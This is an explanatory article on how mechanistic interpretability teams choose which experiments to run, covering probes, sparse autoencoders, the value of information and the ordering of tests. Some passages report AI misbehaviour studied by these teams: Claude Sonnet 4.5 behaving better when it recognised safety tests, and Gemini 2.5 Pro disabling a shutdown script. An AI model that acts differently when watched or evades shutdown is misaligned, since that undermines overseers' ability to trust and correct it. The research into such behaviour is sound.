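# How interpretability teams choose which experiments to run next

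## What is being chosen, and why information is scarce

Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal weights and activations. The weights are the numbers set by training, and the activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and each input. Developers design the training process but don't write the rules a large language model uses to answer a question, so anyone who wants to know how it reached an answer has to examine its internals. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the startup Goodfire and many academic groups have teams that do this.

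Interpretability teams have many more ideas than they can test. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the people who started the field, estimated in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that researchers have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they try. In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind likewise tells newcomers that time is finite and the possible actions are many. A team's output therefore depends a good deal on which ideas it picks. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results.

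### Lines, projects and experiments

A team chooses what to work on at three levels. It chooses a line of research, which is a family of experiments that share one approach, and usually stays with it for months. Within that line it chooses projects, which last weeks. Within a project, someone has to decide every day or every few hours which experiment to run next.

Suppose a team's line of research is detecting bad behaviour from a model's activations instead of its text. One project in that line would be to find out whether the activations show when a model recognises that it is taking a test. One experiment in that project would be to rewrite some ordinary user questions in the style of an exam and check whether a detector that reads the activations mistakes them for real exam questions.

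Feedback on the design of a single experiment arrives within minutes to days, according to *My Research Process*, while feedback on the choice of a problem or a strategic direction can take months or years. Mistakes that take longer to discover also waste more time, from one person's afternoon to a year of several people's work.

Individual experiments also don't clearly show whether a line of research is promising. When a probe fails, the researcher learns a lot about that probe and something about the project. But the line of research may still be sound, since the probe may have failed because the dataset was poor or the model was too small to have the property in question.

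### What an interpretability team does

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's mechanisms as knowing them well enough to predict its behaviour, even on new inputs, or to reach some practical goal, such as monitoring the network for signs of dangerous reasoning. The paper describes two ways of working. In reverse engineering, a team splits the network into parts, guesses what each part does, and tests the guesses. In concept-based work, a team starts from a concept, such as deception, and looks for where the network represents it.

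Anthropic's team long focused on reverse engineering, but over the past year it has shifted towards work it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of specific incidents of model misbehavior (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar shift a year earlier (Nanda, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

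Interpretability teams study a model's activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each list at a given layer holds 2,304 numbers. Teams have a few standard tools for working with these lists.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. The researcher collects activations from prompts that have the property and prompts that lack it, then fits a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the first group and low for the second. Training a probe takes little computing, but it works only for properties the researcher thought to look for.

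A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic used one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising the tests. When the researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

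A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to approximate an activation vector **x** as a sum Σ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ, where the **d**ⱼ are entries in a large learned dictionary of directions and nearly all of the coefficients *z*ⱼ are zero. A typical dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 entries, with between 80 and 320 in use at a time. Researchers hope that each entry matches a concept a person can name, which would let them discover things they did not know to look for. Several laboratories invested heavily in the method, and some have since cut back.

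Probes and autoencoders show what information is present in a model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers intervene, for example by copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

Interpretability teams also use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that researchers can check whether a method finds it. Teams can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. This takes very little effort and no access to the model's internals, but the written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

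### An experiment and its dull explanation

Some researchers suspect that models behave better when they recognise a test. Part of the evidence comes from linear probes, which can separate test prompts from ordinary use with high accuracy. But test prompts also have a distinctive format, with lettered options and a rigid layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines whether the probes detect the model's recognition of a test or just the format.

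She trained a probe on activations from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from the opening messages of real user conversations, with the two sets matched for length. Then she had another model rewrite user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. These were still ordinary requests, so a probe that detected tests should not have flagged them, but it labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed all the conversational prompts that stood in for informal tests. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone, without the exam layout, had almost no effect, because the probe had learned to recognise the layout.

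Devbunova then trained a second probe on data in which layout and purpose varied independently. It mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and detected all the informal test prompts. However, the informal test prompts all came from one dataset and the user messages from another, so the probe may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart.

The study used one 8-billion-parameter model and one GPU, so its results don't show what probes would detect in a frontier model. But it checked a line of research using far fewer resources than the work that relies on such probes.

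### Why it is hard to rank candidates

#### No agreed ground truth

Researchers have no known right answer against which to check an interpretation of a trained model. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that in 2025 the field had no accepted measure of whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful. Researchers can get round this by making artificial data whose components they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at once, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on them. In the more realistic version, where some directions occurred far more often than others, every design reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data, which would normally be considered a decent result. Yet three of the designs had found only 7 to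 9% of the true directions, and the best had found 43%.

The artificial task may well be harder than the real one, since random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 2,304. I would therefore be wrong to apply those percentages to language models.

The gap between the two scores is the more general finding. On a real model, researchers can compute only the first score.

Researchers disagree even about the basic unit of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues summarise the usual view that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is why researchers turned to learned dictionaries. But *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. Such disagreements change what people choose to work on. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) notes that researchers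 who expect a network to consist of dense, tangled correlations have less reason to look for individual circuits in it.

#### Dull alternatives

Many other results resemble Devbunova's. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, applied published deception probes to false statements made without intent to deceive: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", a medieval peasant's account of the world, and an actor rehearsing a line. The probes often fired on these statements.

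Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning it, and the standard analysis of the day found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network can catch some of these errors with little extra work. It does not help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well, which the paper describes as the deeper problem.

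A behaviour can be less interesting than it first looks. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the chain of thought and found that the model had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time, so a long project on the internal mechanism of "self-preservation" would have been a study of an ambiguous prompt.

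#### Slow and ambiguous feedback

Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their research taste each year, because properly testing an idea often takes months. Teams have the same problem. Google DeepMind's researchers felt that their first six months on sparse autoencoders had taught them little about whether the approach would work.

When the feedback does come, it is hard to interpret, because a project can fail through bad luck or poor execution as well as bad judgment. Olah suggests substitutes that take less work, such as asking a mentor to score a list of ideas or seeing what happens when somebody else publishes one of them. He concedes that this feedback is noisier than trying the idea. Published papers are also a skewed sample, since failures tend to stay unpublished.

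#### Models that change

A line of research chosen for last year's models may be a poor fit for this year's. Nanda reported in December 2025 that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that had come to matter, in which large models act over many steps and reason at length. A year later, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That weakens the low-effort method that settled the Gemini case and raises the likely value of methods that read activations, so a 2025 ranking of the two would need to be redone.

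### Time, compute and access

Every project uses researcher time, but the compute needed varies far more from one experiment to the next. A linear probe needs one pass of the model over perhaps a couple of thousand prompts and then a small statistical fit. Each autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real activations took about 12 hours on one GPU, for a single layer of a small model. Comparing three designs, each in its normal form and in three partly random versions, at five levels of sparsity, would take 60 such runs, or 720 GPU-hours. Testing many interventions also takes a lot of compute, because each one typically needs its own run of the model and a large model has a huge number of parts to intervene on.

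Probes and steering vectors require a model's activations, which companies do not normally expose through their public interfaces, so independent researchers work mostly on open models. These are cheaper to study, but it is uncertain how much of what researchers learn from them will carry over to frontier models. Staff at the large laboratories have access to the activations, but cost still affects which experiments they run. Google DeepMind's team began the shutdown investigation with the chain of thought partly because methods that use the internals were expensive on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

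### Priors, baselines and expected value

A prior probability is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the test's result. Nanda warns that many research insights are false by default, which amounts to advice to start with a low prior.

A baseline is a simple existing method that a new method must beat to be worth the extra effort. In the shutdown case, the baseline was reading the chain of thought and changing the prompt, and a more elaborate method had nothing left to add.

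The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one line of research has a 10% chance of producing something worth 50 units and otherwise produces nothing, while a safer line has a 60% chance of producing something worth 6. Their expected values are 5 and 3.6, so the risky line is the better choice if both need the same resources. If the risky line's chance of success is really 5%, its expected value falls to 2.5 and the safer line is better.

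A team would struggle to distinguish those two cases using its own record. Ten independent ideas will all fail about 35% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, and about 60% of the time if each has a 5% chance. Ten failures in a row, which might take three years at the rate Olah describes, would shift the odds toward the 5% estimate by a factor of only 1.7.

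## Theory: what a cheap test is worth

A team that cannot tell from its own record whether a line of research has a 10% or a 5% chance of success can still run a small test before committing to it. Decision theorists have a method for calculating how much such a test is worth, and it needs only arithmetic. One less obvious result is that a line of research can be worth testing even when it would not be worth pursuing without the test.

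### From a score to the value of information

The simplest score for a candidate line is its expected value minus its cost:

score = *pV* − *c*

where *p* is the probability of success, *V* is the value of a success and *c* is the cost of pursuing the line. Value and cost need the same unit. Researcher-weeks will do, if the team can say how many weeks it would give up for the result.

Suppose a line of research has a 20% chance of success, would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and uses resources worth 30. Its score is 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10. A team that has to decide today should drop it, because dropping it scores 0.

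Now suppose the team could learn for certain, before deciding, whether the line is live (it would succeed) or dead (it would not). There is a 20% chance that the line is live, in which case the team funds it and gains 100 − 30 = 70. Otherwise it spends nothing. On average it gains 0.2 × 70 = 14, compared with 0 if it has to decide without knowing. The information is therefore worth 14, even though the line itself has a negative expected value.

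Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave the general rule in *Information Value Theory* (1966), where he imagined a clairvoyant offering to sell the answer:

value of perfect information = E[maxₐ *U*(*a*, *θ*)] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *θ*)]

*U*(*a*, *θ*) is the payoff from action *a* when the true state of the world is *θ*, and E is the average over the possible states. The decision-maker chooses after learning *θ* in the first term and before learning it in the second. No real test reveals *θ* perfectly, but the figure is an upper limit on what any test is worth, so a team can turn down a pilot that costs 15 without checking how accurate it is.

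### What an imperfect pilot is worth

Suppose a cheap pilot experiment passes 80% of the research lines that would succeed and 10% of those that would fail. The team funds the lines that pass and drops the rest.

| The line is | The pilot's result | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| live | pass | 0.16 | 70 | 11.2 |
| live | fail | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| dead | pass | 0.08 | −30 | −2.4 |
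| dead | fail | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 8.8, so the pilot is worth running if it costs less than that. If it costs 3, testing first and funding only after a pass is worth 5.8.

A pass makes the line much more promising, but less so than the pilot's accuracy might suggest. The probability that a line is live and passes is 0.16, and the probability that it is dead and passes is 0.08, so a line that passes has a 0.16/0.24, or 67%, chance of being live. Comparing only the pass rates, 80% for live lines and 10% for dead ones, would give 89%, because it ignores that most lines are dead.

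The general formula for an imperfect test uses its result *y* in place of the true state:

value of a test = Σ P(*y*) × maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *θ*) | *y*] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *θ*)]

The pilot is worth 5.2 less than perfect information, entirely because of its two kinds of error. A false negative, in which a live line fails the pilot, has a probability of 0.04 and makes the team miss a gain of 70, for an average loss of 2.8. A false positive, in which a dead line passes, has a probability of 0.08 and wastes 30, for an average loss of 2.4.

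These figures also show how strict a pilot should be. Relaxing the pass criterion lets through more live lines but also more dead ones. Here, passing another 10% of live lines would gain 1.4, while passing another 10% of dead lines would lose 2.4. Relaxing the criterion is therefore worthwhile only if each 10-point rise in the detection rate raises the false-positive rate by less than about 6 points.

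The two errors also differ in how easily a team can learn from them. The team eventually discovers a false positive, after spending 30 on a line that was a dead end, but it usually never discovers a false negative, because it has stopped working on the line. A team that adjusts its pilots based only on the errors it notices will therefore tend to make them too strict.

### When a result cannot change the decision

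The value of the same pilot depends heavily on how promising the line looked beforehand:

| Chance that the line is live | Score without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −25 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10% | −20 | 7 | 2.9 |
| 20% | −10 | 14 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 0 | 21 | 14.7 |
| 40% | 10 | 18 | 10.6 |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 40 | 9 | 0 |

The pilot is worth most at 30%, where funding the line and dropping it score the same. At 5%, a pass raises the chance only to 29.6%, just short of that break-even point, so the team drops the line either way. At 70%, a fail lowers the chance to 34%, and the team funds the line anyway. In both cases the team learns something from the pilot, but the result has no decision value because the team would do the same thing without it. Before running a pilot, a team can check for this in a few minutes by writing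 down what it would do after each result.

Some methods rank experiments by how much they reduce uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. A line with a 20% chance of being live carries 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and the pilot removes 0.275 bits on average. A different pilot that never misses a live line but passes 25% of dead ones removes more uncertainty, 0.322 bits, but is worth less, since 0.2 × 70 − 0.2 × 30 = 8.0. The number of bits depends only on the probabilities, not on the 70 lost by missing a success or the 30 lost on a wasted project.

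An experiment can provide a lot of information and still have no value for a decision. Suppose a team thinks a concept is equally likely to appear in the first or second half of a model's layers, but plans to train probes on every layer regardless. An experiment that answered this question would yield a full bit of information, more than anyone could learn about whether the line of research is worth pursuing, but it would have no value for the decision because it wouldn't change the team's plan.

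Howard illustrated this point with a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to that profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. Yet at any given precision, learning the rival bid provides only one more bit of information than learning the cost, because the rival bid's range is twice as wide.

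A test can also be worth a lot even if it yields few bits. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), a paper on how to choose among machine-generated hypotheses, notes that a rare event with serious consequences may deserve attention even when the expected information gain is modest. If one model in a hundred had a dangerous hidden goal, a perfect check for it would yield only 0.08 bits on average, but a positive result could stop a release.

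Counting bits can still make sense in basic research. The value of information depends on the decisions the team has in mind, but a finding about how models work may matter to decisions nobody has thought of yet. The reduction in uncertainty may then be the best available substitute for that value, though it is a poor guide to whether a particular line of research deserves six months of work.

### How far to push an inquiry

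Howard's method values information for a single decision. In 1879, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had worked on the broader problem of how to divide a fixed budget among many studies. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes the result as an economic model for selecting research projects and suggests it may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

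Peirce's *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* treats a study as a measurement with a margin of error *r* that more observations reduce. The urgency of a study is the usefulness of a small reduction in that error divided by its cost. Under Peirce's assumptions this comes to

urgency = (*h*/*k*) × *r*⁴ / √(*a* + *r*²)

where *h* reflects the cost of effort wasted through error, *k* reflects the cost of observations, and *a* represents uncertainty from other sources. Doubling *r* multiplies the urgency by between 8 and 16, whereas doubling the value of an answer or halving the cost of observations only doubles it. So in this model the main reason to work on a question is that people know very little about it. Peirce's illustration was early chemistry, in which William Wollaston made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's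 own day could not match them.

The resulting rule is to work on the most urgent study until its urgency falls to that of the next one, then continue both together. In a later restatement, *Economy of Research*, Peirce added that as information becomes more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster. On some subjects, it may not be worth getting any information at all.

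The equation fits interpretability only loosely. The errors in Peirce's equation shrink as observations accumulate, but ten more runs of a probe on a flawed dataset do not correct the flaw. Peirce partly allowed for this when he compared two methods of measuring the same quantity, giving each a constant error that repetition could not remove. If the methods reduce random error equally well for the money, his rule divides spending in inverse proportion to the squares of their constant errors, so a method with half the constant error gets four times the budget. By that reasoning, a team should spend a good deal on a second dataset, or on a second method that goes wrong in different ways, before it spends money on more runs of the first.

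Peirce's idea also explains why the team tests the line that scored −10 even though it believes the line will probably fail. In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup builds decision-theoretic models on Peirce's work and distinguishes deciding which hypothesis to accept from deciding which to pursue, so a hypothesis can be improbable and still be sensible to investigate.

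### The optimizer's curse

The calculation so far treats each estimate as accurate. But when a team scores thirty candidates and picks the highest, the winning score is probably too high, because the team is selecting for lucky errors as well as merit. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates are correct on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

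Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected a simulation error that had made some of their figures too low. When the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time and still overrates the choice by 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a chooser subject to the curse can still decide well. The top-ranked option may well be the right one to pick, but it is a mistake to believe its score. This mistake matters to a research team whenever the score also determines whether to fund anything at all.

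The usual correction is to shrink each estimate *x* towards the average *m* of the group it came from:

corrected estimate = *m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), with *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

*τ* is the standard deviation of the true scores and *σ* that of the errors. Suppose thirty candidate lines have true scores that average −10, with a standard deviation of 10. If *σ* is also 10, then *w* is 0.5, the highest of the thirty estimates will be around +19, and the corrected figure is about +4. If *σ* is 20, *w* falls to 0.2, the highest estimate rises to around +36, and the corrected figure falls to about −1. The less reliable scoring process gives its top candidate a higher estimate, even though that candidate is not worth funding without a test. It may still be a very good candidate for a pilot, because a pilot is worth most when the decision is close.

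Shrinking the estimates can reverse their order if some are noisier than others, but not if all are equally noisy. In the same group of lines, a speculative idea with an estimate of +20 and an error of 20 shrinks to −4, while a familiar one with an estimate of +5 and an error of 5 shrinks to +2. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, citing a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, worries about this in comparisons of AI safety research with cash transfers to the poor, because the value of the research is much more uncertain. Interpretability teams have a milder version of this problem when they compare a new method with an improvement to an old one.

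The winner's curse also affects measured results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in randomized tests of product changes, where companies tend to overestimate the effects of the changes they select for launch. Similarly, a team that runs ten pilots and continues with the best one should expect it to do worse next time. Repeating the winning pilot on new data removes this particular bias and often takes little work.

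Shrinking requires assuming an average and a spread, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that the correction fails if those assumptions are wrong. One remedy is to estimate the average partly from the list of candidates. This helps with random errors, but if the whole team is too optimistic about interpretability, the average of its estimates will also be too high.

### Invented probabilities

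Nobody measured the 20% in the example, and a real team would not have measured its own figure either. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce called such likelihoods "mostly merely subjective" and advised against giving them much weight except in extreme cases. He would test a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seemed a good deal less likely.

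A bad guess at the chance of success often doesn't change the decision to run a pilot. With the payoffs above, a pilot that costs 3 is worth running if the line's chance of success is between about 10% and 59%. A team that can say only that success is "unlikely, but not absurd" can therefore often decide whether to run a pilot, though not whether to run the full project. Studies that compare experts' forecasts with actual results give some idea of how far to trust more precise figures.

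The pilot's error rates are a bigger worry. If it detects only half of live lines, its value falls from 8.8 to 4.6. If it also passes 30% of dead lines, its value is zero. Interpretability teams rarely know these rates, because estimating them requires early results from a set of lines whose outcomes they already know. Some plausible measures of early success may barely separate good methods from bad ones. For example, a pilot that scored autoencoders by the share of variance they reproduce would have passed even the weakest designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data.

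### Explanations nobody has listed

When a team estimates a test's value, it can average only over the possibilities it has thought of. Before Devbunova's experiment, a team planning to use a probe as its pilot might have considered only whether or not the model recognises tests. If the probe had instead learned only the layout of the prompts, its positive result would then have led the team to continue a line of research that was going to fail.

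The loss from such an omission can be large. In the running example, suppose that a quarter of dead lines would pass the pilot because of some effect the team had not considered. The true false positive rate is then 32.5% instead of 10%, and the pilot is worth 3.4 instead of 8.8. If half would pass this way, the pilot is worth nothing.

A team can add "something else" to its list of explanations and give it a probability, but it can't predict results from an explanation it hasn't thought of. As a safeguard, *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* recommends reserving some room for lines of inquiry that could reveal a mistake in the selection itself. For an interpretability team, that might mean giving a colleague a few days to look for a dull explanation of a promising pilot. The formula will tend to undervalue those days because the list doesn't include what the colleague might find.

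### Planning a whole series of tests

Teams usually run a test, look at the result and then choose the next one, so the value of a first test depends partly on what could follow it. At a 5% chance of success, the pilot was worth nothing by itself, so a team that valued each test separately would never run it. But the team might be able to follow a pass with a second, equally accurate pilot whose errors were independent of the first one's. Two passes would then raise the chance of success to 77%, and the plan would be worth almost 2 before subtracting the resources the pilots use.

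The ideal is to plan the whole series at once. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes the cost of the best plan as

*C*(*H*) = minₑ [*c*(*e*) + Σₒ P(*o* | *e*, *H*) × *C*(*H*ₑ,ₒ)]

where *H* is the current set of hypotheses with their probabilities, *c*(*e*) is the cost of experiment *e*, and *H*ₑ,ₒ is what the researcher believes after seeing outcome *o*. The best next experiment is the one that minimises its own cost plus the average cost of everything that follows. The process ends when the remaining hypotheses no longer need distinguishing, which for a team choosing projects may be long before it knows which one is true.

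Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the plan with the fewest tests on average is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The problem remains NP-hard even if each test only checks whether the answer is among three particular candidates, as *Optimum Binary Search Trees on the Hierarchical Memory Model* (2008) explains. Approximate methods exist, but their guarantees are weak. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, gives a method that repeatedly chooses a cheap batch of tests to split the remaining hypotheses into much smaller groups. For *n* hypotheses, its worst-case cost is less than 3.65 log₂ *n* times the best possible, which is 14.6 times for 16 hypotheses.

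A team with a short list of hypotheses can calculate the best plan. With sixteen hypotheses, there are 65,535 possible sets that could survive testing, and a computer can work through them quickly if each test gives a definite answer. With noisy tests, the program must track which tests the team has run and how each came out. Ten pass-or-fail tests have 59,049 such states, and thirty have about 200 trillion. Most interpretability teams would lack credible probabilities to put into the calculation well before it became too large to run.

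In larger problems, researchers look only one or a few steps ahead. King reports that this approach worked for Adam, a robot he and his colleagues built to investigate yeast genes. Adam's choice of experiments was competitive with that of human scientists and substantially more efficient than choosing at random or always running the cheapest experiment first. But Adam worked in a narrow field where its builders could express the competing hypotheses in formal logic, which interpretability researchers can seldom do.

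## Theory: in what order to test the parts of a project

Planning a whole series of tests exactly is usually too hard, but it is simpler for the many research projects in which every part has to succeed and the team stops as soon as one fails. For example, a team that wants to detect lies from a model's activations needs a dataset of honest and dishonest answers, a probe that separates them, and evidence that the probe still works on new kinds of lie. If any part proves impossible, the work on the others was mostly wasted. The team can find the best order by calculating one number for each part and sorting the parts by that number.

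### Why not start with the easy parts?

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues against working through the parts of a project from easiest to hardest, the order that feels most natural. He used to work this way. He would finish the easy parts, then hit an obstacle in the hard one that forced him to rethink the whole plan and throw away what he had finished.

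Steinhardt's rule is to start with the part that provides the most information per unit of time. This isn't necessarily the hardest part, since a part can seem hard either because it may fail or because it may take a long time. He compares a tricky 12-hour calculation that has a 90% chance of success with an unfamiliar 2-hour task that has a 65% chance. Doing the calculation first takes 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 hours on average, and doing the unfamiliar task first takes 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours.

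He gives two ways to measure that, which can give different results. Suppose an easy part takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard part takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If the researcher learns whether a part has failed only after finishing it, doing the easy part first has a 10% chance of saving 240 minutes, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard part first has a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy part should go first.

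Now suppose that failure can show at any moment, with the same chance in every minute of work. If *λ* is the failure rate, a part that takes time *T* survives to the end with probability *p* = e^(−*λT*), so

*λ* = −ln(*p*) / *T*

This gives 0.0035 per minute for the easy part and 0.0038 for the hard part, so the hard part should go first.

| When failure shows | Average time, easy part first | Average time, hard part first |
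| --- | --- | --- |
| Only at the end of a part | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
| At any moment, at a constant rate | 169.9 minutes | 168.5 minutes |

Choosing the better order saves at most 6 minutes. Learning about failures as they happen, instead of at the end, saves more than 75 minutes in either order.

### The exact rule

Sorting the parts of a project gives the best order exactly, as long as the parts succeed or fail independently, so nobody has to check every possible order. Steinhardt believes that his first method does require checking them all, which would make it unworkable for more than a few parts, because *K* parts have *K*! possible orders, or 3,628,800 for ten parts.

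Take any two neighbouring parts with chances of success *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the average time each takes once someone starts it. Doing part 1 first is quicker when

*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ < *c*₂ + *p*₂*c*₁, which rearranges to (1 − *p*₁)/*c*₁ > (1 − *p*₂)/*c*₂

Swapping the two doesn't affect any other part, since the team reaches the later parts with the same probability either way. So if an order isn't sorted by (1 − *p*)/*c* from highest to lowest, the team can save time by swapping some neighbouring pair, and repeating such swaps produces the sorted order.

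If failure shows only at the end, *c* is *T*, and the rule sorts parts by (1 − *p*)/*T*. In the example, this is 0.0033 for the easy part and 0.0025 for the hard one. If failure can show at any moment, the average time spent on a part is (1 − *p*)/*λ*, so (1 − *p*)/*c* equals *λ*. Steinhardt's two methods are therefore the same rule with different assumptions about *c*. Their results are similar for parts that will probably succeed but diverge for parts that will probably fail.

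The rule dates from 1960. According to Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, Price posed the problem in 1959 for factory inspection, where an inspector rejects an item as soon as it fails a test. Price thought the inspector would have to compare every possible order of the tests, but Mitten proved that sorting them was enough. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021) report in *Time-critical testing and search problems* that Boothroyd and Kadane found the same result independently, and they use a swap argument to extend it to tests that run in groups.

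Steinhardt estimates that sorting by failure rate makes research two to three times as efficient, but a gain that large is possible only for projects that will probably fail. When a project succeeds, sorting saves no time because the team has to finish every part anyway. So if a project has a 50% chance of success, the best order can be at most twice as fast as the worst. Steinhardt himself made little progress for over a year, then finished a project every four months on average after he changed his approach. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because he says that other changes helped too.

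### Where the rule needs care

Rough guesses at the probabilities are often good enough for choosing the order, as they are for deciding whether to run a pilot. The ratios for the 12-hour calculation and the 2-hour task differ by a factor of 21, so even a very bad guess would leave the order unchanged. When the ratios are close, as in the other example, choosing the wrong order wastes little time.

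Tan and Nagarajan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, consider it unrealistic to assume exact probabilities, so they give each test a range of probabilities and look for the order with the shortest average time in the worst case. When every part must succeed, the project takes longest if each part is as likely to succeed as its range allows, so a cautious team can sort the parts using the top of each range.

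Some parts have to come before others, as when a team needs a dataset before it can train a probe. Suppose the dataset takes 3 days and has a 95% chance of success, the probe takes 1 day and has a 50% chance, and an unrelated piece of engineering takes 2 days and has an 80% chance. The probe has the highest ratio of failure chance to expected time and the dataset has the lowest, but the dataset still has to come before the probe. The team can treat the two as a single block, which has a ratio of 0.133. The engineering has a ratio of 0.1, so the block should go first. The project then takes 4.9 days on average, instead of 5.16 with the engineering first. Efficient methods exist for simple chains like this one, but the problem is NP-hard when the requirements can form any pattern.

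The parts may also fail together. A poor dataset of lies, for example, may cause both the probe and the test on new kinds of lie to fail. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when the results can depend on each other in any way. With five parts, a computer could still check all 120 orders, but the team would have to estimate how the failures are related, which is harder than estimating five separate probabilities.

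The rule also ignores delay. Agnetis and colleagues show that when the only goal is to minimise the expected cost of the tests, a deadline is the only reason to run them simultaneously. A team that loses something by finishing late has another reason. *Ordonnancement de projets avec échec des activités* (Leus and De Reyck, 2008) describes a drug project with an estimated 16.2% chance of success, where money lost 1% of its value per month. Running the project's activities one at a time gave an expected value of about £10 million, while the best schedule, which ran some of them in parallel, gave about £16 million. Interpretability teams also lose something by waiting, because the models they study go out of date.

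### De-risking

Steinhardt recommends looking for information about a part before trying to finish it, because learning about a failure early can save far more time than reordering the parts. He calls this de-risking, which means finding out with little effort whether a part is feasible. He suggests de-risking every part as far as possible before carrying out the plan. If a project needs a large dataset, for example, he would first download a few thousand examples, read several by hand and compute some summary statistics.

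Suppose that a 30-minute check would catch two-thirds of the failures in the 4-hour part and never raise a false alarm. If the researcher runs the check first, then the easy part, then the hard part, the project takes 177.6 minutes on average instead of 246. Such a check would be worth running as long as it caught more than about a fifth of the failures.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) includes a check of this kind. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Before evaluating any autoencoder, the researchers used known labels, the two names and their order, to build a dictionary of directions. As few as three active entries approximated each activation well, and replacing one entry was enough to edit a name or the order. This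 showed that a good sparse dictionary existed, so it was reasonable to test whether an autoencoder could find one without the labels.

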